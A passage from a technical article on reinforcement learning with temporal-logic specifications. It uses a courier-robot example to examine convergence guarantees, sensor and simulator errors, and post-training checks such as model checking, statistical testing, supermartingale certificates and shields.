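where O is the largest expected number of accepting visits, over all policies, in runs that fail. Among the courier's deterministic memoryless policies, O is 1,000, because "always short" visits the dock 1,000 times on average before it meets the hazard. The bound is then about 20 for γ = 0.99, which says nothing about a probability, and 0.2 for γ = 0.9999. If policies may also randomise, O is infinite. A robot that takes the short route on a fraction q of its departures still fails with certainty, but only after 1,000/q visits on average. The bound is then useless for every γ, even though maximising this return would in fact lead the courier to take the long route.

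Jackermeier and Abate discount every step instead of training with this scheme, because they prefer policies that make progress quickly even if the satisfaction probability is slightly lower. They note that solutions are "not guaranteed to be probability-optimal". The loss is more than slight for the courier, since "always short" is optimal under their objective for every γ below about 0.99975.

### Continuous states

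The state of a cart that balances a pole consists of four real numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. If random disturbances follow a normal distribution, the cart has probability 0 of returning to exactly the same state. The learner then cannot visit every state infinitely often, whatever exploration rule it uses.

In the sink scheme of Hahn and colleagues, every accepting transition leads to a sink with probability 1 − ζ. In a finite MDP, the probability of reaching the sink exceeds the satisfaction probability by at most a constant times 1 − ζ. Kazemi and Soudjani prove the same bound for continuous states, with the further assumption that, for every starting state, the expected number of accepting visits in runs that make only finitely many is bounded over all policies.

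They add that every finite process meets this assumption. This is true if only deterministic memoryless policies are considered, which are finite in number and sufficient for a finite MDP. If randomised policies are allowed, even the courier example violates the assumption, for the same reason that O is infinite.

Their counterexample has the states 1, 2, 3 and so on, and no choices. The process starts in state 2. From state n it falls into state 1 with probability 1/n and stays there forever. Otherwise it moves on to n + 1. Let all states except 1 be accepting. (The paper excludes state 2, but its formula for the sink includes it.) The process gets as far as state n with probability

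1/2 × 2/3 × … × (n − 2)/(n − 1) = 1/(n − 1),

which tends to 0, so the satisfaction probability is 0. The expected number of accepting visits is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite. The probability of reaching the sink is (1 − ζ) ln(1/(1 − ζ))/ζ.

| ζ | Probability of reaching the sink | The same, divided by 1 − ζ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.256 | 2.6 |
| 0.99 | 0.047 | 4.7 |
| 0.999 | 0.0069 | 6.9 |
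| 0.9999 | 0.00092 | 9.2 |

As ζ approaches 1, the error still tends to 0, but the last column grows without limit, so no constant times 1 − ζ bounds the error. The counterexample therefore refutes only the rate of convergence.

The limit can also fail when the agent has infinitely many choices. Suppose a robot can take a safe action, which leads to an endless accepting loop with probability 0.9 and otherwise to a dead end. For every whole number n, it can also enter a corridor with n accepting states followed by a dead end. Every corridor violates the specification, but a robot in the n-th corridor reaches the sink with probability 1 − ζⁿ. This exceeds 0.9 from n = 230 if ζ is 0.99, and from n = 2,302 if ζ is 0.999. Whatever the value of ζ, some corridor has a higher sink probability than the safe action, so a learner that maximised this probability would choose a policy that always violates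 the specification. The assumption rules this environment out.

Because the bound on accepting visits depends on the unknown dynamics, Kazemi and Soudjani also give upper and lower bounds on the optimal satisfaction probability that don't require it. The upper bound is the highest probability of reaching the sink in the product for the formula. For the lower bound, the engineer builds the product for the negated formula, finds the lowest probability of reaching its sink, and subtracts it from 1. If the learned policy fails to minimise that probability, the lower bound is looser but still valid, as long as the engineer measures the policy's sink probability correctly. The upper bound can become invalid when learning is imperfect, because a poor policy may give a number below the optimal satisfaction probability.

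The lower bound is valid only if the automaton for the negation never has to guess, because otherwise a policy can avoid the sink by guessing wrong. The negation of the courier's specification is "eventually the hazard, or from some point on never the dock", and the second alternative requires a guess. A policy can guess that the robot will never return to the dock, enter the automaton's trap state when the robot does return, and so never reach the sink. The supposed lower bound is then 1, and would be even if both routes were hazardous.

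With continuous states, there may also be no optimal policy for a learner to converge to. Kazemi and Soudjani note that whether one exists is an open problem, although policies within any ε > 0 of the best value do exist. In their experiments on a cart-pole with four state variables and a boat with six, learning directly from the sink reward did not converge in 24 hours. Training first on relaxed versions of the specification and then tightening them produced policies in less than 1.5 hours, although the theorem does not distinguish between the two procedures.

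### Two versions of one guarantee

In the 2019 version of *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance*, Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening limit their theoretical guarantees to finite state spaces. They write that guarantees for uncountably many states are not possible in general, and they support the continuous case only with experiments. The 2023 version introduces an algorithm for continuous states and actions that is guaranteed, "under certain assumptions", to find a policy with the highest probability of satisfying the specification.

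The proof in the 2023 version divides the states of the induced Markov chain into transient ones and finitely many recurrent classes, which are sets that the chain never leaves and in which it keeps returning to every state. Every finite chain has this structure, but a continuous one may not. For example, a robot that drives forever along an endless road with a charging station every kilometre visits charging stations infinitely often but never returns to any state. The proof also assumes that a step without progress earns a reward of exactly 0, but in the continuous case Hasanbeig and colleagues add a small random reward at every step to keep the network's weights from remaining identical. The 2019 wording therefore describes what they prove more accurately.

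The experiments can't settle the matter. The 2023 article lists seven tasks whose state spaces it treats as infinite: five with a Mars rover, the cart-pole and the video game Montezuma's Revenge. None of them has a reference value for the optimal satisfaction probability, and five have no learned estimate either. Where a model checker could supply a reference value, the estimates were usually close to it. However, on one frozen-lake task with 400 states, where the learner used an ordinary table, its average estimate was 0.735 and the correct value was 0.972.

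### Missed hazards and hidden variables

The proofs assume that the labels are correct, and deep learners depend on this too. Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025) point out in *One Subgoal at a Time* that an agent that can sense only blue regions cannot learn to reach a green one if the regions are placed at random.

Suppose the courier's hazard sensor misses nine hazards out of ten, independently of everything else. After a missed hazard, the automaton stays in "ok" although the run has violated the specification. The Q-table then converges to the values of an environment in which the risk per short trip is 0.0001 instead of 0.001. In that environment, the short route has the higher return unless γ exceeds 0.999975. With γ = 0.9999, this courier learns the short route, although it would learn the long route with a perfect sensor.

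Misses need not be independent. If the hazard occurs only in the dark and the sensor is a camera that needs light, the camera misses every occurrence. The observed risk is then 0, even in a log of a million trips, and the learner converges to "always short" for every γ below 1.

False alarms cause a different problem. If the sensor falsely reports a hazard with probability one in a million on each trip, by either route, then a run that keeps returning to the dock ends up in "failed" with probability 1. The highest satisfaction probability in the recorded product is therefore 0. Every policy attains it, so convergence to an optimal policy doesn't rule out any policy.

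Correct labels are not enough if the state leaves out something that matters. Suppose half of all buildings have a loose cable in the alley that the robot can't see, which raises the risk per short trip to 0.002, and the other half have no hazard. The average risk over all buildings is 0.001 on a first trip, and in an MDP with that risk, "always short" has a satisfaction probability of 0. The true probability is 0.5, because in half of the buildings the robot never meets a hazard. After 3,000 clean trips, the probability that there is no cable is about 99.8 per cent, but a policy that depends only on the robot's location and the automaton's mode can't use this information.

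In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent receives observations that depend on a hidden state. In principle it can replace the hidden state with a belief, which is a probability distribution over the hidden states given everything observed so far. Beliefs are the states of an ordinary MDP, but the convergence theorem still does not apply. To update a belief, the agent needs the transition and observation probabilities, which it does not know. Beliefs are also continuous, even with only two hidden states, so they do not fit into a finite table.

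What researchers can prove about POMDPs is correspondingly weaker:

- Satinder Singh, Tommi Jaakkola and Michael Jordan showed in 1994 that Q-learning on raw observations still converges if the behaviour policy is fixed. But the limit depends on that behaviour policy, and the greedy policy need not be the best one available.
- Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that no algorithm can decide, for every POMDP, whether some policy reaches a goal with more than a given probability. This holds even if the algorithm knows all the probabilities.
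- Krishnendu Chatterjee, Martin Chmelík and Mathieu Tracol showed in 2013 that an algorithm can decide whether some finite-memory policy satisfies an ω-regular specification with probability 1. It takes exponential time and needs to know the model.

### Training in a simulator

A convergence theorem applies to the MDP that the learner samples from, which for a robot trained in a simulator is the simulated MDP.

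Suppose the programmer of the courier's simulator overlooked the hazard, so p is 0. Both routes satisfy the specification with probability 1, and the short route has the higher return for every γ below 1. Q-learning converges to "always short", as the theorem guarantees, and a model checker applied to the simulator would confirm a satisfaction probability of 1. In the real alley, where p is 0.001, the same policy has satisfaction probability 0, and further training in the simulator cannot change this.

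If the simulator's probabilities are off by at most 0.001 per trip, the probability of any event within n trips is off by at most 0.001n. For the courier, that is at most 0.1 over 100 short trips. Because the bound grows with n, it is uninformative over an infinite run.

Errors in the size of a probability matter less than missing transitions. Whether a policy satisfies the specification with probability 1 depends only on which transitions are possible, so a simulator with p = 0.01 or p = 0.0001 has the same optimal policy as the real alley. An engineer who suspects a hazard can therefore exaggerate its probability in the simulator. With p = 0.05, the learner meets the hazard after 20 short trips on average, and any γ above 0.988 gives the right route. This works only if someone has thought of the hazard and some policy satisfies the specification with probability 1. If no policy does, the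 ranking of policies may depend on the true probabilities.

### How well deep learners do

Several recent papers train one network to carry out LTL tasks not seen in training. Jackermeier and Abate's DeepLTL trains on random sequences of labels to reach and labels to avoid. The agent receives a reward of 1 for completing a sequence and −1 for reaching a forbidden label. Given a new formula, DeepLTL builds the LDBA, lists the paths that lead into an accepting cycle, and follows the one with the highest estimated value. The network can't process an infinite sequence, so DeepLTL cuts each one off after k visits to an accepting state, and the estimated value covers only those k visits.

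Jackermeier and Abate trained the agent for 15 million steps in each of three environments: LetterWorld, a 7 × 7 grid of letters; ZoneEnv, in which a robot moves between coloured regions; and FlatWorld, a plane with overlapping regions. They repeated the training with five random seeds and tested each trained agent for 500 episodes. The table compares DeepLTL with GCRL-LTL, an earlier method that learns to reach single labels and combines these skills. The success rates cover 16 tasks that an agent can complete in finite time. The last two columns cover two tasks per environment in which the agent must visit certain places repeatedly.

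| Environment | Success rate, DeepLTL | Success rate, GCRL-LTL | Accepting visits per episode, DeepLTL | Accepting visits per episode, GCRL-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld | 0.97 to 1.00 | 0.82 to 1.00 | 17.84 and 3.05 | 6.74 and 1.49 |
| ZoneEnv | 0.90 to 0.98 | 0.85 to 0.89 | 4.16 and 1.71 | 3.14 and 1.31 |
| FlatWorld | 0.86 to 1.00 | 0.00 to 0.82 | 12.12 and 6.98 | 7.20 and 4.64 |

For a task such as "eventually reach e, then f", a successful episode proves that the run satisfies the formula, so the success rate estimates the satisfaction probability. Ending episodes after a fixed time can only bias this estimate downward, because the agent might have succeeded later. The number of accepting visits instead estimates how fast the agent makes progress.

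In the courier example, the wrong policy scores higher on this measure. In an episode of 600 steps, "always long", which satisfies the specification, returns to the dock 100 times. "Always short" makes about 300 trips. Even if only the returns before its first hazard count, it scores about 259 on average, more than twice as high as "always long".

*Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2025) describes a graph neural network that outperformed two other methods on most tasks. On the infinite tasks, neither of the other two learned to satisfy the specification consistently, and all methods succeeded less often as the tasks became harder. In a paper of the same title, Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026) give the network each step of a task as a short logical formula. They report that their method significantly outperforms earlier ones on a wide range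 of tasks.

Guo and colleagues treat labels to avoid as hard constraints during training instead of giving a negative reward for them. For infinite tasks, they count accepting visits only in episodes without a violation, and report the violation rate separately. That rate would reveal the danger of the courier's short route, which leads to a hazard in about 26 per cent of 600-step episodes. If the risk per trip were one in a million, the rate would be 0.03 per cent, which would round to 0.00 in a table of proportions with two decimals, but the satisfaction probability would still be 0.

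## Checking the policy that was learned

Success rates and counts of accepting visits describe how a policy behaved for a while, but they do not bound its satisfaction probability. An engineer can obtain such a bound without a convergence theorem. Once training stops, the policy is a fixed rule, and it no longer matters whether a Q-table, a neural network or a person produced it. The engineer can calculate its satisfaction probability from a model, test it in repeated runs, or prove a property of it with a certificate. A shield instead blocks dangerous actions, so that even a bad policy stays safe.

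### Model checking the induced Markov chain

A probabilistic model checker needs a finite MDP with all its transition probabilities, a policy and a formula. It computes the probability that a run under that policy satisfies the formula. Shao and Kwiatkowska used the model checker PRISM every 10,000 steps during training. Their program wrote the environment and the current policy as a Markov chain in PRISM's input language, and PRISM evaluated the formula on it. Training on the frozen lake lasted 6,000 episodes of 200 steps, so each training run included up to 120 checks. They repeated every experiment 100 times.

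One of their models is small enough to follow by hand. On a grid of 40 cells, the robot must eventually stay in cells labelled a and never enter a cell labelled c. The top row has nine cells labelled a but leads to a dead end without that label. The better route leads down to a gate. From there, the robot moves with probability 0.8 to a cell labelled a, where it can stay forever, and with probability 0.2 to a cell labelled c. The policy uses a three-state automaton as memory, so the chain has 120 states.

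PRISM combines this chain with a deterministic automaton for the formula, finds the accepting bottom strongly connected components, and solves linear equations for the probability of reaching one. For the policy that goes through the gate, this probability is 0.8, the optimal value. PRISM evaluates the labels of the run, so a run that satisfies the formula counts even if the policy jumps too early in its own automaton.

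In these checks, the learner did not converge to the optimal policy on this grid with a discount factor of 0.9, or with rewards of up to 0.5 per accepting state. It did converge with a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards of up to 0.1, and more cautious values did not prevent convergence. Comparing returns could not have shown this reliably, because changing the settings also changes the returns.

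For the courier's policy "always short", the graph search finds a single bottom component, consisting of the dock, the alley and the hazard in mode "failed". This component is not accepting, so the result is 0. The same chain can also be used to calculate probabilities for limited missions, such as the probability that the robot completes 1,000 short trips without a hazard.

If the engineer knows only an interval for each transition probability, a model checker can compute the lowest and highest possible satisfaction probabilities. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses PRISM for these models, called interval MDPs. If the courier's risk lies between 0.0005 and 0.002, "always short" has satisfaction probability 0 throughout the interval. But 1,000 clean trips support only an interval from 0 to about 0.003, so the lowest satisfaction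 probability is 0 and the highest is 1.

Model checking also requires a finite state space small enough to analyse. Shao and Kwiatkowska ran all their tests on small grid worlds. A policy that steers by camera doesn't have such a state space, although an engineer may be able to check a simplified finite model of the policy.

### Counting failures in test runs

Statistical testing needs no transition probabilities, only the ability to run the policy repeatedly. The engineer switches off exploration, fixes the number of runs n in advance, starts each run afresh and counts the successes. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 bounds the error of the observed success rate. The probability that it differs from the true rate by ε or more is at most

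2 exp(−2nε²).

For an error below 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, this gives n = 18,445. The formula does not depend on the number of states or p_min, so it works equally for an 18-entry table and a large neural network. Unlike a PAC guarantee for a learning algorithm, the result applies only to the policy the engineer tested.

The figure of 18,445 runs is enough for only one policy. Suppose an engineer tests 20 versions of a policy saved during training and keeps the one with the best score. That score is probably too high, because luck partly determined which version scored best. A bound that holds for all 20 versions at once takes 33,424 runs of each. It takes fewer runs to choose a version first and then test only that one in 18,445 new runs.

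Every run must also end with a verdict, so an engineer can test "no hazard in 1,000 trips" this way, but not the courier's full specification.

For a robot that has never failed, there is a sharper calculation than Hoeffding's. If the risk per trip is p and trips are independent, the probability of N clean trips is (1 − p)ᴺ. The largest p for which this is still at least 5 per cent is the 95 per cent upper bound on the risk. After N clean trips, the upper bound on the probability of a failure in the next M trips is therefore

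1 − 0.05^(M/N).

| Clean trips so far | Bound for the next 100 trips | Bound for the next 1,000 | Bound for the next 10,000 | Bound for an endless mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26% | 95% | practically 100% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 3.0% | 26% | 95% | 100% |
| 298,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.6% | 100% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 100% |

After 1,000 clean trips, the engineer still cannot rule out a 95 per cent chance of at least one failure in the next 1,000. Lowering that bound to 1 per cent takes about 298,000 clean trips. No number of clean trips gives a useful bound for an endless mission, because a finite record cannot rule out every risk above zero.

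Testing whole missions gives the same figure. If the robot completes 299 independent missions of 1,000 trips each without a hazard, the bound on a mission's failure probability is 1 per cent. Hoeffding's formula would require 18,445 missions for the same margin, because it covers every possible success rate and does not use the fact that no hazard occurred.

Testing works well against the hazard in the courier example. At a risk of 0.001 per trip, "always short" would pass a test of 298,000 trips with a probability of about 10⁻¹³⁰. If the risk were one in a million, it would pass 74 per cent of the time. Passing would then be the right result for a mission of 1,000 trips, since only about one such mission in a thousand would fail, but the policy's satisfaction probability would still be 0.

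Safety standards express requirements as failure rates. IEC 61508, the international standard for the functional safety of electronic control systems, has four safety integrity levels. For functions that operate continuously, the lowest level requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours on average, and the highest requires fewer than one per 100 million hours. If a short trip takes the courier one minute, its 298,000 failure-free trips amount to about 5,000 hours, and the upper bound on the failure rate is still 60 times too high for the lowest level. Showing by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that the robot meets that level would take about 300,000 hours without a failure. That is 34 years for one robot, and the highest level would take 34,000 years.

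The standard and the formula also set different goals. A robot that fails once in 200 million hours meets the standard's highest level and has a less than 0.1 per cent chance of failing during 20 years of service, but its probability of satisfying G ¬hazard is 0.

### Certificates that decrease along runs

A certificate proves a statement about endless runs by checking single steps. For the policy "always long", let W be the number of steps left until the robot is next at the dock:

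| State, in mode "ok" | dock | c₁ | c₂ | c₃ | c₄ | c₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Two checks show that the policy satisfies the specification with probability 1. First, every step from these six states leads to another of the six, so the robot never reaches the hazard or mode "failed". Second, W is never negative and falls by 1 at every step outside the dock, so the robot must return to the dock. W may rise again at the dock, but the same argument applies after each visit.

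When steps are random, W only needs to fall on average. A supermartingale is a process whose expected next value never exceeds its current value. A supermartingale certificate consists of a function W and an invariant, a set of states that the policy never leaves. W must be nonnegative on the invariant, and outside the accepting states its expected value must fall by at least some fixed ε > 0 per step. "Always short" cannot have such a certificate. Any invariant that contains its starting state also contains the failed states, where W would have to keep falling forever without becoming negative, which is impossible.

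*Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2024) gave the first certificates of this kind for all ω-regular specifications, including on infinite state spaces. Its method proves only that a policy satisfies a specification with probability 1. The method searches for a polynomial W and, if needed, a polynomial policy.

#### A value function as a certificate

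An RL algorithm already estimates a function of the state, namely the expected return V. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, show that under suitable rewards this function yields a certificate. For specifications that require infinitely many visits to accepting states, the reward is 1 in those states and 0 elsewhere. If the policy satisfies the specification with probability 1 and the expected time to the next visit has an upper bound, then

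W = 1/(1 − γ) − V

is a valid certificate. The reason is that V rises as the next reward gets closer, so W falls.

For "always long" with γ = 0.9, W falls by at least 0.14 at every step, from 8.74 at c₁ to 7.87 at the dock. The policy passes the check even though 0.9 is far below 0.99975, the threshold for learning it with this reward. That threshold comes from comparing two policies, which the certificate does not require. "Always short" has the higher return at γ = 0.9, but it fails the check because in every failed state V is 0 and W stays at 10.

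Abate and colleagues tested the idea on a 20 × 20 grid where the robot moves as intended two thirds of the time. They used eight specifications, with automata of up to seven states, and two policies for each. The certificates passed for all eight satisfying policies and failed for the other eight. PRISM independently computed a satisfaction probability of 1 for each satisfying policy and between 0.02 and 0.83 for the others. The check does not give a probability, so it does not distinguish a policy that almost always fails from one that succeeds in five runs out of six.

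These experiments involved no learning, since Abate and colleagues computed V exactly from the known transition probabilities. A learned V has errors, and they do not settle what effect these errors have. For "always long" with γ = 0.9, an error below 0.07 in every state cannot reverse a fall of 0.14, so the certificate would still pass the check. Any function that passes is a valid certificate, however the engineer obtained it. But the check uses the expected value of W after the next step, and calculating that requires a model.

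#### Probabilities below 1

*Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) extends certificates to probability bounds such as "with probability at least 0.99". It combines a safety function, which bounds the probability of ever leaving a chosen set of states, with a liveness function, which shows that a run that stays in the set visits accepting states infinitely often.

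Their example is a random walk on the real line that starts between 2 and 3. At each step it moves by a random amount between −2 and 1, uniformly distributed, but once it passes 100 it stays where it is. The specification is to be at or below 0 infinitely often. The safety function is

V(x) = −9 + (5/16)x.

The checks take a few lines:

- At the start x is at most 3, so V is at most −8.06, which is below the declared limit η = −8.
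- The average move is −1/2, so V falls on average by ε = 5/32 per step.
- The moves span a range of 3, so the change in V spans 15/16, which is within the declared range M = 1.

By a known theorem, the probability that V ever reaches 0 is then at most exp(8ηε/M²) = e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005. Since V is 0 at x = 28.8, with probability at least 0.99995 the walk stays below 28.8 and so never gets stuck above 100.

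While x is above 0, the liveness function is 183.5 + 0.75x, which falls by 0.375 per step on average. The walk therefore keeps returning to 0 or below unless it leaves the safe set. The liveness function must be nonnegative, but as printed it is negative in one automaton state for positions above 9,494. The walk never goes above 101, so restricting the invariant to positions up to 101 repairs the certificate.

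The bound is valid but very loose. A similar argument with an exponential function shows that the walk passes 100 with probability below 10⁻⁶⁴.

Henzinger and colleagues also find certificates automatically. Their program writes V as a polynomial with unknown coefficients, turns the conditions into inequalities and passes these to a constraint solver. It solved 11 problems, all with a single state variable, in 0.35 to 172 seconds each on a laptop. In five of them it also found the controller. The method requires polynomial dynamics and a polynomial controller. If the solver finds nothing, the result is "unknown", because a good policy may have no certificate of this form.

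A neural network can represent more functions than a low-degree polynomial. Researchers have trained networks as certificates for stability, for reaching a target, and for reaching a target while avoiding obstacles. According to Abate and colleagues, no method that learns from data existed as of May 2026 for ω-regular specifications in general. When states are continuous, a neural certificate must meet its conditions at every point of the invariant, so testing it at sampled points does not prove that it is valid.

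### Shields

A shield checks each action the policy chooses before it is carried out, and replaces the action if it is unsafe in the current state according to a model. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) describes the guarantees of a classical shield, which permits an action only if the robot can still avoid every bad state with certainty afterwards. If the robot starts in a safe state, it never reaches a bad one, and the shield never interferes with a policy that is already safe. Both guarantees hold within the assumed model.

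A classical shield blocks the courier from choosing "short" because the alley can lead to the hazard. The engineer only has to know that this transition is possible, not how likely it is. The shield works from the first training step, so the courier avoids the violations that unrestricted exploration would cause.

#### Shields that accept some risk

In many environments every action carries some risk, so a classical shield cannot prevent every failure. Probabilistic shields permit a limited risk instead. The rule in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* permits an action if, with the best choices afterwards, the robot can stay safe for the next h steps with probability at least 1 − θ. With θ = 0.01, this rule permits the courier's short route, because a single short trip is safe with probability 0.999. But the rule permits the short route again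 at every later departure, so it never stops a robot from taking that route every time.

Heck and colleagues show that the usual shields of this kind do not guarantee any overall level of safety. They also prove that no shield can both keep the total risk within a limit and leave every safe policy unchanged. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot into one of two rooms, each with a safe action and an action that certainly ends in disaster, and the permitted risk is 0.5. A policy that takes the disastrous action in only one of the rooms is just within the limit, whichever room it is. A shield that leaves all such policies unchanged must permit the disastrous action in each room, so it also permits a policy that takes it in both and is certain to fail. The shield can't prevent this because, in one room, it has no information about what the policy would have done in the other.

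A safe shield must therefore block some safe policies. Heck and colleagues propose several compromises:

- A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the branches that the run did not take. It is safe, but in their experiments it permitted the same actions as a classical shield.
- An optimistic shield assumes the best about those branches. It blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, and its safety guarantee is weak.
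- A saturated shield is safe and cannot permit any further policy without losing its guarantee. Their algorithm approaches such a shield step by step from recorded runs, and every intermediate shield is safe. It may need a large number of records.

Another approach adds safety information to the state. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds a larger MDP in which the permitted actions keep the agent safe with a chosen probability, during and after learning. For the courier, the added information could be the number of short trips left. If the robot may make ten short trips and must then always take the long route, it avoids the hazard forever with probability 0.999¹⁰, or about 0.99. To set this limit, the engineer must know that the risk per short trip is at most 0.001.

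*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most shields assume such knowledge and that engineers seldom have it. Its method estimates a set of possible transition probabilities from samples and permits exactly the policies that meet an LTL formula with the required probability even under the worst case in the set. The shield is then safe with high confidence rather than certainty. For the courier, however, the samples have to include trips through the alley, and a shield that blocks the alley until the risk is known prevents the robot from collecting them.

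#### What the learner converges to

With a fixed shield, Q-learning still converges if it tries every permitted action infinitely often, but only to the best policy the shield permits. If a mistaken model places the hazard in the corridor, the shield blocks "long" and leaves only "short", so the learner converges to "always short", as the theorem guarantees. If the shield instead blocks "short", only "long" remains at the dock, and the learner converges to the right policy for every discount factor.

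A shield for G ¬hazard also does not ensure G F dock. If the robot could park in c₃, the shield would permit it to stay there forever, because parking there would be safe. The learned policy would still determine whether the robot keeps returning to the dock.

The engineer has to keep the shield in place after training. If the learner never tries "short", the table entry for "short" keeps its initial value. With γ = 0.9999 and γ_B = 0.99, the true value of "long" is about 0.953, so if all entries start at 1 and the engineer removes the shield, the greedy policy takes the short route on its first departure.

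### What each method assumes

Model checking, certificates and shields can all share the same error when they use the same model, so their agreement is not additional evidence. If the model omits the hazard, as the courier's faulty simulator did, "always short" passes the model checker, a function that is 1 in the alley and 0 at the dock is a valid certificate, and a shield does not block the route.

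Test results apply to later runs only if the test runs resemble them. If half of all buildings have a loose cable in the alley, an engineer who runs 298,000 test trips in one building has a 50 per cent chance of having picked one without a cable. A record of no failures there would not show how the policy performs in a building with one. To show with 95 per cent confidence that at most 1 per cent of buildings have a cable, the engineer must test about 300 randomly chosen buildings and find no cable in any of them. If a cable causes a failure on one trip in 500, the engineer needs about 3,450 trips in each building to have a 99.9 per cent chance of detecting a cable that is there.

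Tests can also refute a model. If the risk per trip is one in a million in the model and the robot meets the hazard within its first 1,000 trips, the model is almost certainly wrong, because that event has a probability of only 0.1 per cent under the model. But the certificate for "always long" requires the risk in the corridor to be exactly 0, and no number of trips without incident can show that. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as a floor plan that shows no stairs along the route.
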